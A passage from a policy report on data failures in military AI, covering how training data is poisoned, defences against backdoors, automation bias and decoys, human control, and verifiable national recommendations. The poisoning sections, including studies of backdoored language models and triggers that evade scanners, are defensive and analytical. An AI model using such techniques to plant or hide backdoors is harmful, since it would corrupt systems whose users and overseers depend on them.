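- *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) simulated a classifier that identifies how a radio signal carries its information. Poisoning 5 per cent of the data made the backdoor work about 95 per cent of the time, while two older attacks needed 12 and 15 per cent for the same result. For the drone's archive, 5 per cent would be 2,500 images.

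So a few hundred to a few thousand images would probably be enough to poison an archive of 50,000, whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the archive or a fixed number of images. Military archives are often small, so even an attacker who needs a fixed share needs few images. It is unclear whether the number would stay constant in much larger image archives. The training also differs, since the face-recognition network was trained on its data 100 times, while the language models were trained on each poisoned document about once.

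Attackers may not need to know much about the model either. Khan and Abusaqer used the same white square against three types of classifier, and it worked on all of them. Printed patterns that fool an unpoisoned model often depend on fine detail that a distant camera can't resolve, but someone who poisons the training data can choose a trigger as plain as a stripe. The trigger still has to look similar in the training images and on the battlefield.

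Puscas's sentence is easier to defend if it is about access. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their material into the training set, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Anyone can publish text that a language model may later learn from, so the 2025 result applies most directly to armed forces that use such models, for example to summarise intelligence. A closed archive of drone footage is much harder to reach, but an intruder or bribed annotator with access could poison it easily because only a small number of images is needed.

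### Provenance records and signed datasets

Puscas's table of defences lists federated learning, differential privacy and secure multi-party computation. All three are meant to protect data privacy rather than detect corrupted images. Federated learning, in which many users improve a shared model without pooling their data, can also help an attacker. Hershkovitz describes how a few compromised vehicles could upload false data and bias a fleet's shared navigation model.

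A provenance record shows where each image came from, how developers processed it and who handled it. It may not stop an attack, but investigators can use it afterwards to identify which images to remove and which models to retrain. A cryptographic signature made when an image is collected reveals any later change to it. The labels need signatures too, because annotators add them later and an intruder could mark ambulances as targets without changing the images.

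These methods reliably detect changes made to data after it is signed, but they do not detect false data that was signed in the first place. A photograph of a staged scene can have a valid signature, and so can a wrong label from a bribed annotator. Hershkovitz adds that full records are expensive to keep for large volumes of data, and that signatures are hard to use in real-time systems. How far states should have a duty to keep such records is a question of data governance.

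### Filtering the training set

Checking the images by eye works for crude label changes but works poorly for subtle alterations. Han and colleagues cite a study by Zeng and others in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples of 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86 per cent of the images that an attacker had altered subtly without changing the label.

Many automatic filters compare the training data with a reference set that the developers believe is clean. These filters work badly if the reference set is poisoned too. Zeng and others found that one poisoned image among 100 was enough to make one such filter perform worse than random selection.

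Han and colleagues propose a filter that uses a small set of images already verified as either clean or poisoned. A neural network trained on other data describes every image as a list of numbers. The filter then gives each unchecked image this score:

s = Σ wⱼgⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(τ × similarity to verified image j)

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ determines how heavily the score favors the most similar images. If the poisoned examples have a total weight of 3 and the clean ones a total weight of 1, the score is 0.75, so the image looks suspicious.

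They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Against each of three clean-label attacks without triggers, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 and discarded less than 2 per cent of the data, including at most about 520 good images. The attacks then succeeded no more than 5 per cent of the time. They also report that the filter was the only defence they tried that suppressed backdoors without discarding too much data.

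The verified poisoned examples are hard to get. An armed force that has caught one saboteur could use the affected images to look for other poisoned ones, but a force that suspects nothing has no such images. Filters that work without verified examples tend to discard a lot of good data, which is a serious loss when a force has only a handful of pictures of an enemy vehicle.

### Scanning, retraining and voting

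A buyer who receives only the finished model can't filter its training data, but can scan the model for backdoors. One method, trigger inversion, searches for the smallest change that pushes almost any image into a particular class. If a tiny patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Another method blends incoming images with others or disturbs them, then checks for predictions that stay unusually stable, because a trigger can override everything else in the picture.

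A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Hershkovitz warns that trigger inversion relies on triggers being small and stable. The umbrella in *CIS-BA* is not a fixed patch, and its size varies between images. In the face-recognition experiments, one backdoor needed two triggers at once. It worked on 99.95 per cent of images with both but only 1.2 per cent with one, so a search for a single patch might well miss it. According to Hershkovitz, many of the best detectors do only slightly better than chance when less than 1 per cent of the data is poisoned.

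Retraining from scratch on verified clean data is the most reliable repair. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data takes less computation but is less certain to work. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a language model that switched from English to German in response to a trigger, the backdoor weakened slowly, and at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Removing suspect parts of a network can also work, but it can harm the network's normal performance.

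Another defence is to divide the training images among many models and use the label that gets the most votes. Suppose 100 models each train on 500 of the drone's images, with no image used twice, and 75 of them vote "civilian bus" and 25 "military truck". An attacker who corrupted 20 images could change at most 20 votes, so "civilian bus" would still win by at least 55 to 45. This guarantee holds for any kind of poisoned image. But 450 poisoned images scattered at random would reach about 99 of the 100 models, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Each model would also be less accurate because it trained on only 1 per cent of the data.

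Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because attackers must choose their poisoned examples first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the model. Puscas, by contrast, thinks attackers generally have the advantage. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a developer that keeps its data and has time to check them. It is much weaker for an armed force that buys a finished model from a supplier that built it on someone else's public model.

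### Whether it has happened to a military system

No confirmed poisoning of a fielded military system appears to be on the public record. Hershkovitz calls poisoning an operational threat, but none of the primer's four representative cases involves a weapon or any other military system:

- In 2016, users fed abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours.
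- In 2023, researchers demonstrated how to poison Wikipedia snapshots and web image collections.
- The pro-Russian Pravda network placed links to its articles in Wikipedia, where they can enter the training data of language models.
- In a research experiment, poisoned data changed a model's recommended doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

Tay is the clearest example of outsiders corrupting a system in public use, and is relevant to any military system that learns from data it encounters in operation. The primer's discussion of military sensors relies partly on an experiment with stickers on a stop sign, which tested evasion on an unpoisoned model.

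Other writers have not reported a military case either. A 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense says it is unclear whether the US Department of Defense has found poisoning in its own systems. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, proposes poisoning the AI of adversaries such as China and Russia, but does not describe an actual operation.

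The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Cummings notes that militaries do not readily share performance problems, and an attacker whose backdoor worked would want to keep it secret for reuse. Even the system's owner might mistake the result for an ordinary misclassification. There may also have been few opportunities so far, because most AI in weapons is still rules-based, according to Cummings. Engineers write the rules for these systems instead of training them on examples, so there is no training set to poison. This is changing as armed forces try to put neural networks into weapons.

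## Predictability, trust and human control

Missing, false and poisoned data can all make a weapon do something its users did not expect, and the users may never find out why. In UNIDIR's studies, human control is an important part of the answer. It often helps, but a person who sees only the machine's data is likely to repeat the machine's mistakes.

### What predictability and understandability mean

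In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asked how well people must be able to predict what military AI will do (predictability) and understand why it does it (understandability) in a given use. According to *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's press release for the study, both ideas were central to the debate on autonomous weapons, but their exact meaning was still unclear.

A system's reliability is how rarely it fails, while its predictability is how well people can anticipate what it will do. A drone that classifies 97 per cent of vehicles correctly is fairly reliable, but it is unpredictable if nobody can tell which vehicles it will get wrong. A drone that confuses buses with trucks every evening at dusk is unreliable at that hour but quite predictable, so its commander can keep it on the ground then.

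People can also understand a system without being able to predict its effects. Suppose a simple weapon attacks anything hotter than 60 degrees within a certain square kilometre. An operator can understand this rule at once, but can't predict what the weapon will hit without knowing which hot objects will enter the area.

Spazian and colleagues, summarising the 2020 study, write that both qualities depend on factors outside the system, including the environment and the user's capacity to understand the system. An engineer with a week to test the drone's model will understand it better than an operator with ten seconds to approve a strike. The drone is also more predictable over the dry farmland in its training images than over a town in January. If it keeps learning, last year's experience with it may no longer apply.

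Autonomous weapons are even harder to predict when they interact with other machines or face an enemy. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) compares them with trading algorithms, whose rapid reactions to one another have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Commanders may not want their weapons to be too predictable, since an enemy who can anticipate them can counter them. They need weapons that only their own side can predict, which is difficult if the enemy has captured one.

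### Before, during and after use

*The Black Box, Unlocked* examines predictability and understandability at three stages, according to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a short outline of the study. The stages matter because different people need different knowledge at each.

Predictability matters most before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Spazian and colleagues write that reviewers of an autonomous weapon would have to anticipate how it performs in its proposed environments, model how it could fail, and judge whether its operators could respond. They add that existing tests are poorly suited to these assessments. If the weapon changes through learning, reviewers may have to revise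 their findings regularly.

During use, operators must decide whether to rely on the system's output and when to stop the system. In Popular Science, Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked how a soldier can judge a machine's recommendation without knowing why the machine made it. But an explanation is useful only if the soldier has time to read it. Puscas notes that most methods of explaining AI decisions require expertise in AI, and that a simplified explanation may not match how the system reached its decision. For example, software might highlight a truck's wheels as the reason for an alert when the model had relied mostly on the road.

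After use, investigators need to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects, took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm, and followed the law and their rules of engagement. Understandability matters most at this stage because the outcome is already known. Investigators have more time than operators, but they may lack the images and scores if the weapon destroyed itself in the attack.

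Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that soldiers need explanations of how AI systems work. Many autonomous weapons in service, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, usually contain no AI. Wood argues that explanations of opaque systems mainly help the engineers who design and repair them. Soldiers, in Wood's view, need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, much as they would with an animal they work alongside. An explanation might even do harm by making the system seem less prone to error than it is.

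This is convincing for familiar conditions but less so for new ones. Someone who had watched Shaya's radar network only in familiar scenes would have had little reason to expect poor results in new ones, but an engineer who knew how much it relied on the background would have expected a drop. The comparison with animals is also weak because an update can replace a drone's model overnight, while a dog changes little from day to day. Still, soldiers don't need to understand the model if engineers can turn what they know into a simple instruction, such as not to use the drone over types of terrain missing from its training images.

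### Trust calibration and automation bias

Puscas explains that operators with poorly calibrated trust may accept wrong outputs because they trust a system too much, or ignore correct ones because they trust it too little. Research that Puscas cites divides the influences on trust into three groups. A drone operator may be inclined to trust machines in general (dispositional trust), may be tired or under attack (situational trust), and may remember forty successful missions with this drone (learned trust). Data failures particularly undermine learned trust, because forty successful missions in July are little evidence of how the drone will perform in snow.

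Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a bus. In an error of omission, the operator fails to notice a problem because the system gave no alert. Errors of omission are a serious danger with aerial detectors like those in *AegisBench*, which missed almost everyone in real night images.

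People are especially likely to become complacent when a system has worked well for a long time. If one alert in 200 is wrong and an operator handles 20 alerts a day, ten days pass between errors on average, and by then the operator may have stopped checking carefully. Multitasking also encourages complacency, because people who trust the machine can turn their attention to something else. Skills fade with disuse too, so an operator who has monitored a screen for months may be slow to take over in a crisis.

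Training doesn't necessarily prevent automation bias. Puscas cites a 2023 study by Horowitz and Kahn, who propose that people with the least knowledge of AI tend to distrust it, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and the effect levels off as knowledge increases. If this is right, a short introductory course could make operators more prone to automation bias.

In 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Its operators had too little training, confusing displays and only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. If they did nothing, the system fired. Puscas blames a combination of factors and not a failure of the system itself, which seems to understate the system's faults. Operational training had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the army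 had neither corrected the fault nor included it in the training protocols. The operators had trusted the system "without question", and investigators did not find that they had been negligent.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a comparable problem. According to Puscas, who mistakenly describes the victim as a passenger, the designers had not made the car warn its safety driver when its vision software had trouble identifying a possible threat. The car also could not detect that the driver was distracted. The company was relying on the driver to correct the software without providing any way to know when it needed correcting.

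Much of the automation bias research that Puscas cites comes from aviation, driving and general studies of automation, and some of it is decades old. It is good evidence that people rely too much on machines, but it doesn't show how often an operator would approve a wrong alert from a modern target classifier.

### How decoys change the meaning of an alert

Trust can become miscalibrated even when the detector and its operator work exactly as before. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. Its detector reports 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the others. If b is the share of vehicles that are military, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is:

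bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, and a system correctly flags 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 950. Exactly half of its alerts are correct, because military vehicles are so rare that the two groups produce equal numbers of alerts. If decoys and disguises raise the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent, only one alert in five is correct.

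| | Alerts on military vehicles | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| False-alarm rate of 20% | 47.5 | 190 | 20% |

The enemy could produce the same number of false alerts by adding 150 inflatable trucks to the scene, three for each military vehicle, if the detector reported the decoys as often as real trucks.

The confidence score on the screen may not change when the enemy puts out decoys, because the classifier computes it from the image, which does not show how many decoys there are. A good inflatable truck can score 0.94, just like a real one. An operator who learned before the decoys appeared that half the alerts were right would then trust them far too much.

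A stricter threshold reduces ordinary errors but does not help against good decoys. Wood assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will set their systems conservatively, accepting more missed targets to attack fewer wrong ones. Suppose that, among 50 military vehicles and 950 others, the stricter setting finds 80 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly reports 1 per cent of the others. It produces 40 correct alerts and 9.5 false ones, so 81 per cent of alerts are correct. If 150 inflatable trucks are added and the system reports 80 per cent of them too, false alerts rise to 129.5 and only 24 per cent of alerts are correct.

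Decoys also use up the operator's time. At the original setting, alerts rise from 95 to about 238. An operator who had ten seconds for each alert would have four if the total time stayed the same. If the operator realises what is happening and starts rejecting most alerts, the enemy still benefits, because some of the rejected alerts are for real trucks.

Operators could recalibrate their trust by checking a random sample of alerts. If half of all alerts were correct, a sample of 20 would contain four or fewer correct ones less than 1 per cent of the time, so such a result would be a clear warning that the true share is lower. But the check needs better information than the drone's own video, in which a burnt decoy may look like a destroyed truck.

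### When a person can correct the machine

Whether human control helps when data are vulnerable depends on what the person can see. Suppose an operator reviews every alert in the example with the 150 inflatable trucks. From the drone's video, the operator recognises 80 per cent of the ordinary false alerts as civilian vehicles, but approves 95 per cent of the objects that look like military trucks, whether real or inflatable. If the operator also had an infrared image from another aircraft, it would expose 90 per cent of the decoys, because they have no warm engines.

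| What the operator can see | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Decoys approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, no decoys present | 45.1 | 9.5 | 0 | 83% |
| Video, 150 decoys present | 45.1 | 9.5 | 135.4 | 24% |
| Video and independent infrared, 150 decoys present | 45.1 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 66% |

With only the video, the operator does little better against decoys than a weapon with no operator, which would be right 20 per cent of the time. The operator still reduces the number of civilian vehicles attacked from 47.5 to 9.5, and an attack on a decoy mainly wastes ammunition. Human control can therefore be worthwhile even when it fails against the deception. But if the enemy made buses look like military trucks in the video, the operator would approve most of those attacks too.

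In Puscas's two scenarios about civilian buses, the operators hold back when someone has painted the buses but approve the strikes when someone has altered the dataset. Altered labels would not change the video, so the operators in the second scenario may have had pictures of buses on their screens all along. If so, automation bias kept them from using those pictures. More time, or a display that hid the score until they had looked at the picture, would have helped them more than better sensors.

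An independent check requires more than another screen. A second drone with the same model will probably make the same mistake, and a map that takes its position from the same false satellite signal will show the same wrong location. A report from soldiers on the ground or an image from a different kind of sensor is more useful, but people may still reject it. UNIDIR notes that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did not believe some of their instruments because the readings contradicted what they thought the plant could do.

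UNIDIR concluded in 2016 that human-machine teams alone would probably not be enough to prevent lethal accidents. It argued that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, a small fault can spread before anyone understands it, and automation often makes the human's job harder. Surprises are most likely when the machine acts without being instructed immediately beforehand, the user has a poor idea of how it works in different situations, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing. An autonomous weapon out of radio contact could easily meet all three conditions.

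Adding a person as a backup can create new risks. People may take more chances because they expect another part of the system to catch errors, and each additional safeguard makes the system harder to understand. Safety also competes with other military aims. For example, a commander may order radio silence to preserve surprise, which prevents the operator from stopping a weapon that starts to behave dangerously.

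Most of this evidence comes from aircraft, nuclear plants and other older technologies. It supports the claim that human supervision cannot prevent all accidents, but it does not show that an autonomous weapon would be safer without supervision.

### What 198 experts would delegate

Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe UNIDIR's attempt to make the question of human control more concrete. Between September 2020 and June 2021, 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries took part in six regional exercises. They considered four scenarios of land warfare between two states, which differed in the type of target and the danger to civilians. For each step of an attack, the experts chose among four arrangements:

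- Full direct control: the system has no autonomy in that step.
- Human in the loop: the system needs a person's approval for specific actions.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself, but a supervisor can correct or stop it.
- Human off the loop: the system acts without supervision.

The table summarises the experts' preferences, with a possible data failure added for each step.

| Step | What the experts preferred | How bad data could affect it |
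|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | The most autonomy. Legal experts wanted approval by a person where the danger to civilians was higher | False satellite signals lead the drone to the wrong road, or a decoy passes for a truck |
| Target: final checks before the attack | More human involvement where the danger to civilians was higher | An old map omits a new clinic |
| Engage: carry out or cancel the attack | Generally the strictest control. Views were evenly divided if the target's location was known and there was little or no danger to civilians | Jamming blocks an order to cancel |
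| Assess the result | Widely divided | The drone reports a burnt decoy as a destroyed truck |

The experts were most willing to delegate the steps in which much of the deception would occur. A person who takes over for the final checks works from what the system found and tracked, including its mistakes. The experts partly recognised this, saying that the right degree of autonomy in one step depends on the degree in the others. A requirement for human approval before an attack should also specify which information the person gets from outside the system.

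Human control also depends on the radio link. Many legal experts considered human approval or veto potentially acceptable in some circumstances, but Persi Paoli and colleagues note that this assumed some communication at all times. If the enemy jams the link, a weapon that needs approval can't attack, but one that only allows a veto can still go ahead unless its designers have programmed it to stop.

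The exercises ended without consensus, but Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that systems performing every step without human control are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. They write that limited autonomy in selected tasks "might be" all three, depending on the circumstances and on proper operational and legal safeguards. Spazian and colleagues, writing in the same year, qualify the first conclusion with "in all likelihood".

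That caution is justified. Few experts chose complete autonomy, but UNIDIR used the scores to start discussions, not as statistical evidence. The exercises covered only land warfare and left out software that helps people plan attacks. The technical judgements in them date from 2021 and assume gradual progress. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the 2026 tests on radar and aerial images show that recognition models can still fail badly in new conditions.

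Limits on autonomy can also depend on vulnerable data. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a weapon permitted to attack only uninhabited machines. If incomplete data about a building lead it to attack people, the restriction has failed. A limit on flight time or the number of shots is more robust, because the weapon can enforce it with an internal clock or counter.

### Responsibility for a failure nobody foresaw

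Suppose a weapon mistakes the hot radiators in a house for soldiers, an error that no test had revealed, and kills the family inside. According to Spazian and colleagues, people who had no specific reason to expect a data problem would not have been required to guard against it and could not reasonably be held responsible for failing to. Yet everyone knew that autonomous systems fail, which may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. The researchers call this the "known unknowns" paradox.

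Whether a commander is to blame depends largely on how precisely they must foresee the harm. If commanders were responsible only for failures they could describe in advance, almost nobody would be to blame for the radiators. Armed forces would also have an incentive to test less, so that they knew of fewer specific failures. If knowing that such weapons sometimes fail were enough, even careful commanders would be to blame for every error.

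An intermediate standard seems more workable. The commander would be at fault for omitting precautions suited to a weapon that fails in unexpected ways, but not for failing to foresee the radiators. These precautions might include keeping the weapon away from inhabited buildings or requiring an independent check before an attack.

Investigators should also ask who knew what, since a failure that surprises the operator may be familiar to someone else. The Patriot's crews did not have the warning that came out of operational training. The people who left that warning out of the training protocols bear more responsibility for the gap than the crews do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that black-box decisions can obscure human accountability, but poor records and communication can also obscure it, even when the technology is simple.

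States in the GGE on LAWS have agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This leaves open which human should be held responsible. The operator or commander is the easiest to identify, but UNIDIR warned in 2016 that operators and designers could become scapegoats for systems they can't reasonably understand or control. Punishing them would do little to prevent further accidents.

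UNIDIR therefore places much of the responsibility on policymakers, who decide what kinds of systems are acceptable. This makes sense for decisions that shape every later use, such as buying a weapon that gives its crew ten seconds to object. It is less helpful for convicting an individual, since dozens of people may have contributed to the decision over several years. Even when no single soldier is guilty, victims may still have a claim to compensation from the state, because Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

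Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision on weapon reviews, proposes a legal requirement of "explicability". This would prohibit some kinds of system, give reviewers a basis for examining new ones, and make it easier to judge responsibility after an attack. However, it is hard to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. Hernandez, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the black box* that AI decisions are often opaque, which makes it hard to base governance on understanding a system's internal workings. States also mean different things by transparency, which can cover anything from explainability to reliability, according to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI. A supplier might satisfy one state's requirement with test results but have to show another state how the model reaches its decisions.

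The most restrictive option in UNIDIR's 2016 paper is to prohibit autonomous weapons, or to impose a moratorium until states agree how to prevent accidents and verify that they have done so. Anyone who wanted to introduce such a weapon would first have to demonstrate that it was safe. UNIDIR thought at the time that a prohibition or moratorium was unlikely, and considered technical standards and risk assessments as an alternative. Under either approach, it would matter who has the burden of proof. Gaps in testing would count against deployment if the armed force had to show that its weapon was safe enough, but would make it harder to hold the people who left them responsible if victims had to show that someone should have foreseen the failure.

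## Recommendations a state can check on its own systems

A state needs evidence of how its own weapons behave, and UNIDIR has suggested many ways to produce it, from separate test data to repeated legal reviews. Most of these suggestions describe a sensible activity without defining an acceptable result, so a ministry could follow all of them and still not know whether its drone was fit for use.

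### A five-part test

A state can check its systems against a recommendation if the recommendation specifies who acts, what they do, what they measure, what result counts as a pass, and who checks. "Training data should be of appropriate quality" specifies none of these. A verifiable rule for the drone might require the contractor to run the finished classifier on 300 pictures that government staff took of civilian buses in snow, on different days and at different sites. The drone passes if it classifies no bus as a military truck. A test office outside the drone programme repeats the trial with its own pictures.

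A recommendation can meet all five conditions and still achieve little. For example, anyone can verify that a ministry has appointed a data officer, but the ministry's data may be as bad as before.

A state also has to know which of its systems contain AI. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a testing guide from the US research institute IDA, describes how the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked procurement programmes whether they involved AI. None responded, although the center itself had counted several hundred that did. Budgets or politics may be part of the reason. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the US think tank CNAS, recommends finding such systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test and maintain, without relying on suppliers or programme offices to report them.

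### What UNIDIR asks of states at home

Kostopoulos ended the 2019 primer with five questions for policymakers. If governments regulate these weapons, who is best placed to give guidance on standards for military data? How can designers show that they have dealt with data risks when secrecy and intellectual property rules protect their software? How could militaries be more open about their use of data, and is that desirable? What indicators would help operators and commanders judge the quality and integrity of their data? What must governments do to secure data at every point from creation to use?

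A year later, in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel proposed that states and others adopt a common vocabulary for predictability and understandability, look at civilian work on both, study what determines the appropriate level of each, develop standard metrics, and assess whether training and testing can prepare people for unpredictable AI.

Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) considers policy and technical solutions. Spazian and colleagues cite it for two tasks in the legal review of a weapon. Reviewers should judge whether operators could respond to problems, and whether the training and testing environments closely match the planned operational ones and are free of harmful bias.

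The most detailed recommendations are in UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), which Afina drafted. They cover everything from data collection to the disposal of old systems, but are explicitly not prescriptive. UNIDIR planned to finish them by the end of 2024 and then write a commentary on each, but still listed them as drafts in 2026.

*Bytes and Battles*, the 2024 paper by Afina and Grand-Clément, adds procedures for the data themselves. Its most practical contribution is a list of twelve questions about where a dataset came from and what has happened to it since.

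The table applies the five-part test to the short statement of each recommendation, leaving aside the discussion around it. "Partly" means the statement implies an answer or gives only a general one.

| Recommendation | Study | Who acts | Action | Measure | Pass mark | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a body to guide standards for military data | Kostopoulos, 2019 | No | Partly | No | No | No |
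| Designers show that they have reduced data risks | Kostopoulos, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Militaries explain how, when, why and on what legal basis they use data | Kostopoulos, 2019 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Give operators indicators of data quality | Kostopoulos, 2019 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Governments secure the whole data chain | Kostopoulos, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
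| Adopt a common vocabulary | Holland Michel, 2020 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explore civilian initiatives | Holland Michel, 2020 | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Study what makes a level appropriate | Holland Michel, 2020 | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Develop standard metrics for predictability and understandability | Holland Michel, 2020 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Assess training and testing regimes | Holland Michel, 2020 | No | Partly | No | No | No |
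| Legal reviewers compare training and test environments with planned use | Spazian and colleagues, citing the 2021 study | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Legal reviewers evaluate whether people could respond to problems | Spazian and colleagues, citing the 2021 study | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Keep test data separate from training data | UNIDIR, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
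| Clean, validate and update datasets regularly | UNIDIR, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Keep a national repository of approved training datasets | UNIDIR, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Test in realistic and adversarial conditions | UNIDIR, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Evaluate systems periodically while in service | UNIDIR, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
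| Repeat legal reviews | UNIDIR, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Record and analyse incidents | UNIDIR, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Trace each dataset with twelve questions | Afina and Grand-Clément, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Attack or review data to find weaknesses | Afina and Grand-Clément, 2024 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Appoint a chief AI data officer | Afina and Grand-Clément, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

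Keeping test data separate from training data comes closest to a complete and useful rule, because a computer can check that no file appears in both sets. But two frames from the same video are different files with nearly the same picture, so a state should divide the data by flight or site.

None of the recommendations specifies who should do the checking. The 2024 guidelines come closest, because in them UNIDIR separately asks states to set up audits, internal assessments and, where appropriate, third-party reviews. Internal assessments are weak on their own, because the contractor wants to sell the drone and the office that ordered it usually wants it in service.

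A ministry can fill most of the gaps through its contracts. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) point out that procurement rules aren't laws, but developers have to meet them to win contracts. They also suggest that militaries explore standard certification for AI safety and reliability, modelled on existing specifications for software and cybersecurity.

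### Tests in bad conditions and under deception

UNIDIR writes in its guidelines that testing must simulate the full range of operational contexts, including rare cases that may reveal weaknesses. UNIDIR's own argument about known unknowns implies that nobody can do this. A ministry can instead give its suppliers a list of conditions, such as smoke, dust, dusk, snow, false satellite signals, inflatable trucks and painted roofs, and set a pass mark for each. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common simulation tools, which may include shared models of enemy threats. Suppliers would then find it harder to pass tests by simulating a weak enemy.

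An auditor would ask for the test report, with separate results for each condition and each serious type of error, because overall accuracy isn't enough. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that AI systems can match or exceed human performance on average and still make errors that seem nonsensical to people. A ministry might tolerate a drone that misses one truck in ten but not one that misidentifies one bus in a hundred as a truck. The report should also list untested conditions, so that commanders know where they have no evidence.

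US rules already require something similar. Persi Paoli and Afina quote the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which calls for "realistic system developmental and operational test and evaluation" and for systems that the relevant personnel can audit. The US Department of Defense (2025) accepts in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include their sensitivity to small changes in input, the complex way their output depends on training data, and the opacity of some models. A stated list of conditions is therefore more credible than a promise to test everything.

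The contractor shouldn't have free access to the test images. UNIDIR warns that developers might optimise a system for the test data and make it perform worse in the real world. A test office could keep a set of images secret and replace it after a few rounds of testing, because developers can learn something about the images even from a pass or fail result. Porter and colleagues recommend also testing how well a system adapts to related tasks, since developers can raise its score on one task by making it harder to change or upgrade later.

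### Records of where data came from

The traceability questions in *Bytes and Battles* would make a good first draft of a provenance record. Afina and Grand-Clément ask:

- where the data came from, who collected them and why
- what methods and parameters the collectors used
- whether anyone has processed the data, and how, why and by whom
- what cleaning and quality checks the data have been through
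- how the data have been stored
- whether anyone has sold the data, on what terms, and whether anyone will sell them again
- which laws apply and who owns the data
- whether the data have trained AI models, and how and why

For a weapon, the record should also show the season, weather, viewing angle and sensor for each image, because a buyer needs these details to compare the archive with the place where the drone will fly. It should name the person who assigned each label and list every model version that used each image.

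An auditor would ask for this record and for a signed list of the exact files used to build the current model. Spot checks can miss poisoned images. Suppose a saboteur adds 200 images without proper records to the archive of 50,000, enough for the striped-bus backdoor described earlier. An auditor who traces 300 images at random has a chance of about (1 − 0.004)³⁰⁰, or 30 per cent, of missing all 200. Software should therefore check every record for missing entries and changed files, while people check a sample to see whether the entries are true.

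Suppliers may resist sharing this information. Porter and colleagues report that commercial secrecy had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers, and recommend that testers obtain rights to the decision software and the data that systems generate. CNAS wants contracts to require information about design techniques, partly to prevent "hidden AI" that users and testers don't know about. Afina and Grand-Clément add that contracts should keep data from being locked in with one company. A ministry has the most power to insist on these terms before it signs a contract.

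The national repository that UNIDIR proposes would make such records easier to keep, since staff would check each training set against legal, ethical and technical requirements before approving it. The repository would also be an attractive target, because an intruder who corrupted one approved dataset could affect every weapon that used it. It would therefore need stronger protection than the scattered archives it replaced.

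### Operating limits and gradual fielding

Spazian and colleagues ask for a comparison between test and field environments, which a state can check if someone writes down the limits of the tests. For the drone, an operating-limits sheet might permit flights over dry farmland and grassland, by day, at 200 to 600 metres, with a working satellite receiver. Each entry should refer to a result in the test report, and the auditor would look for entries that don't. The drone's software can enforce the limits on height and time of day, but the commander has to judge whether the terrain is within the limits.

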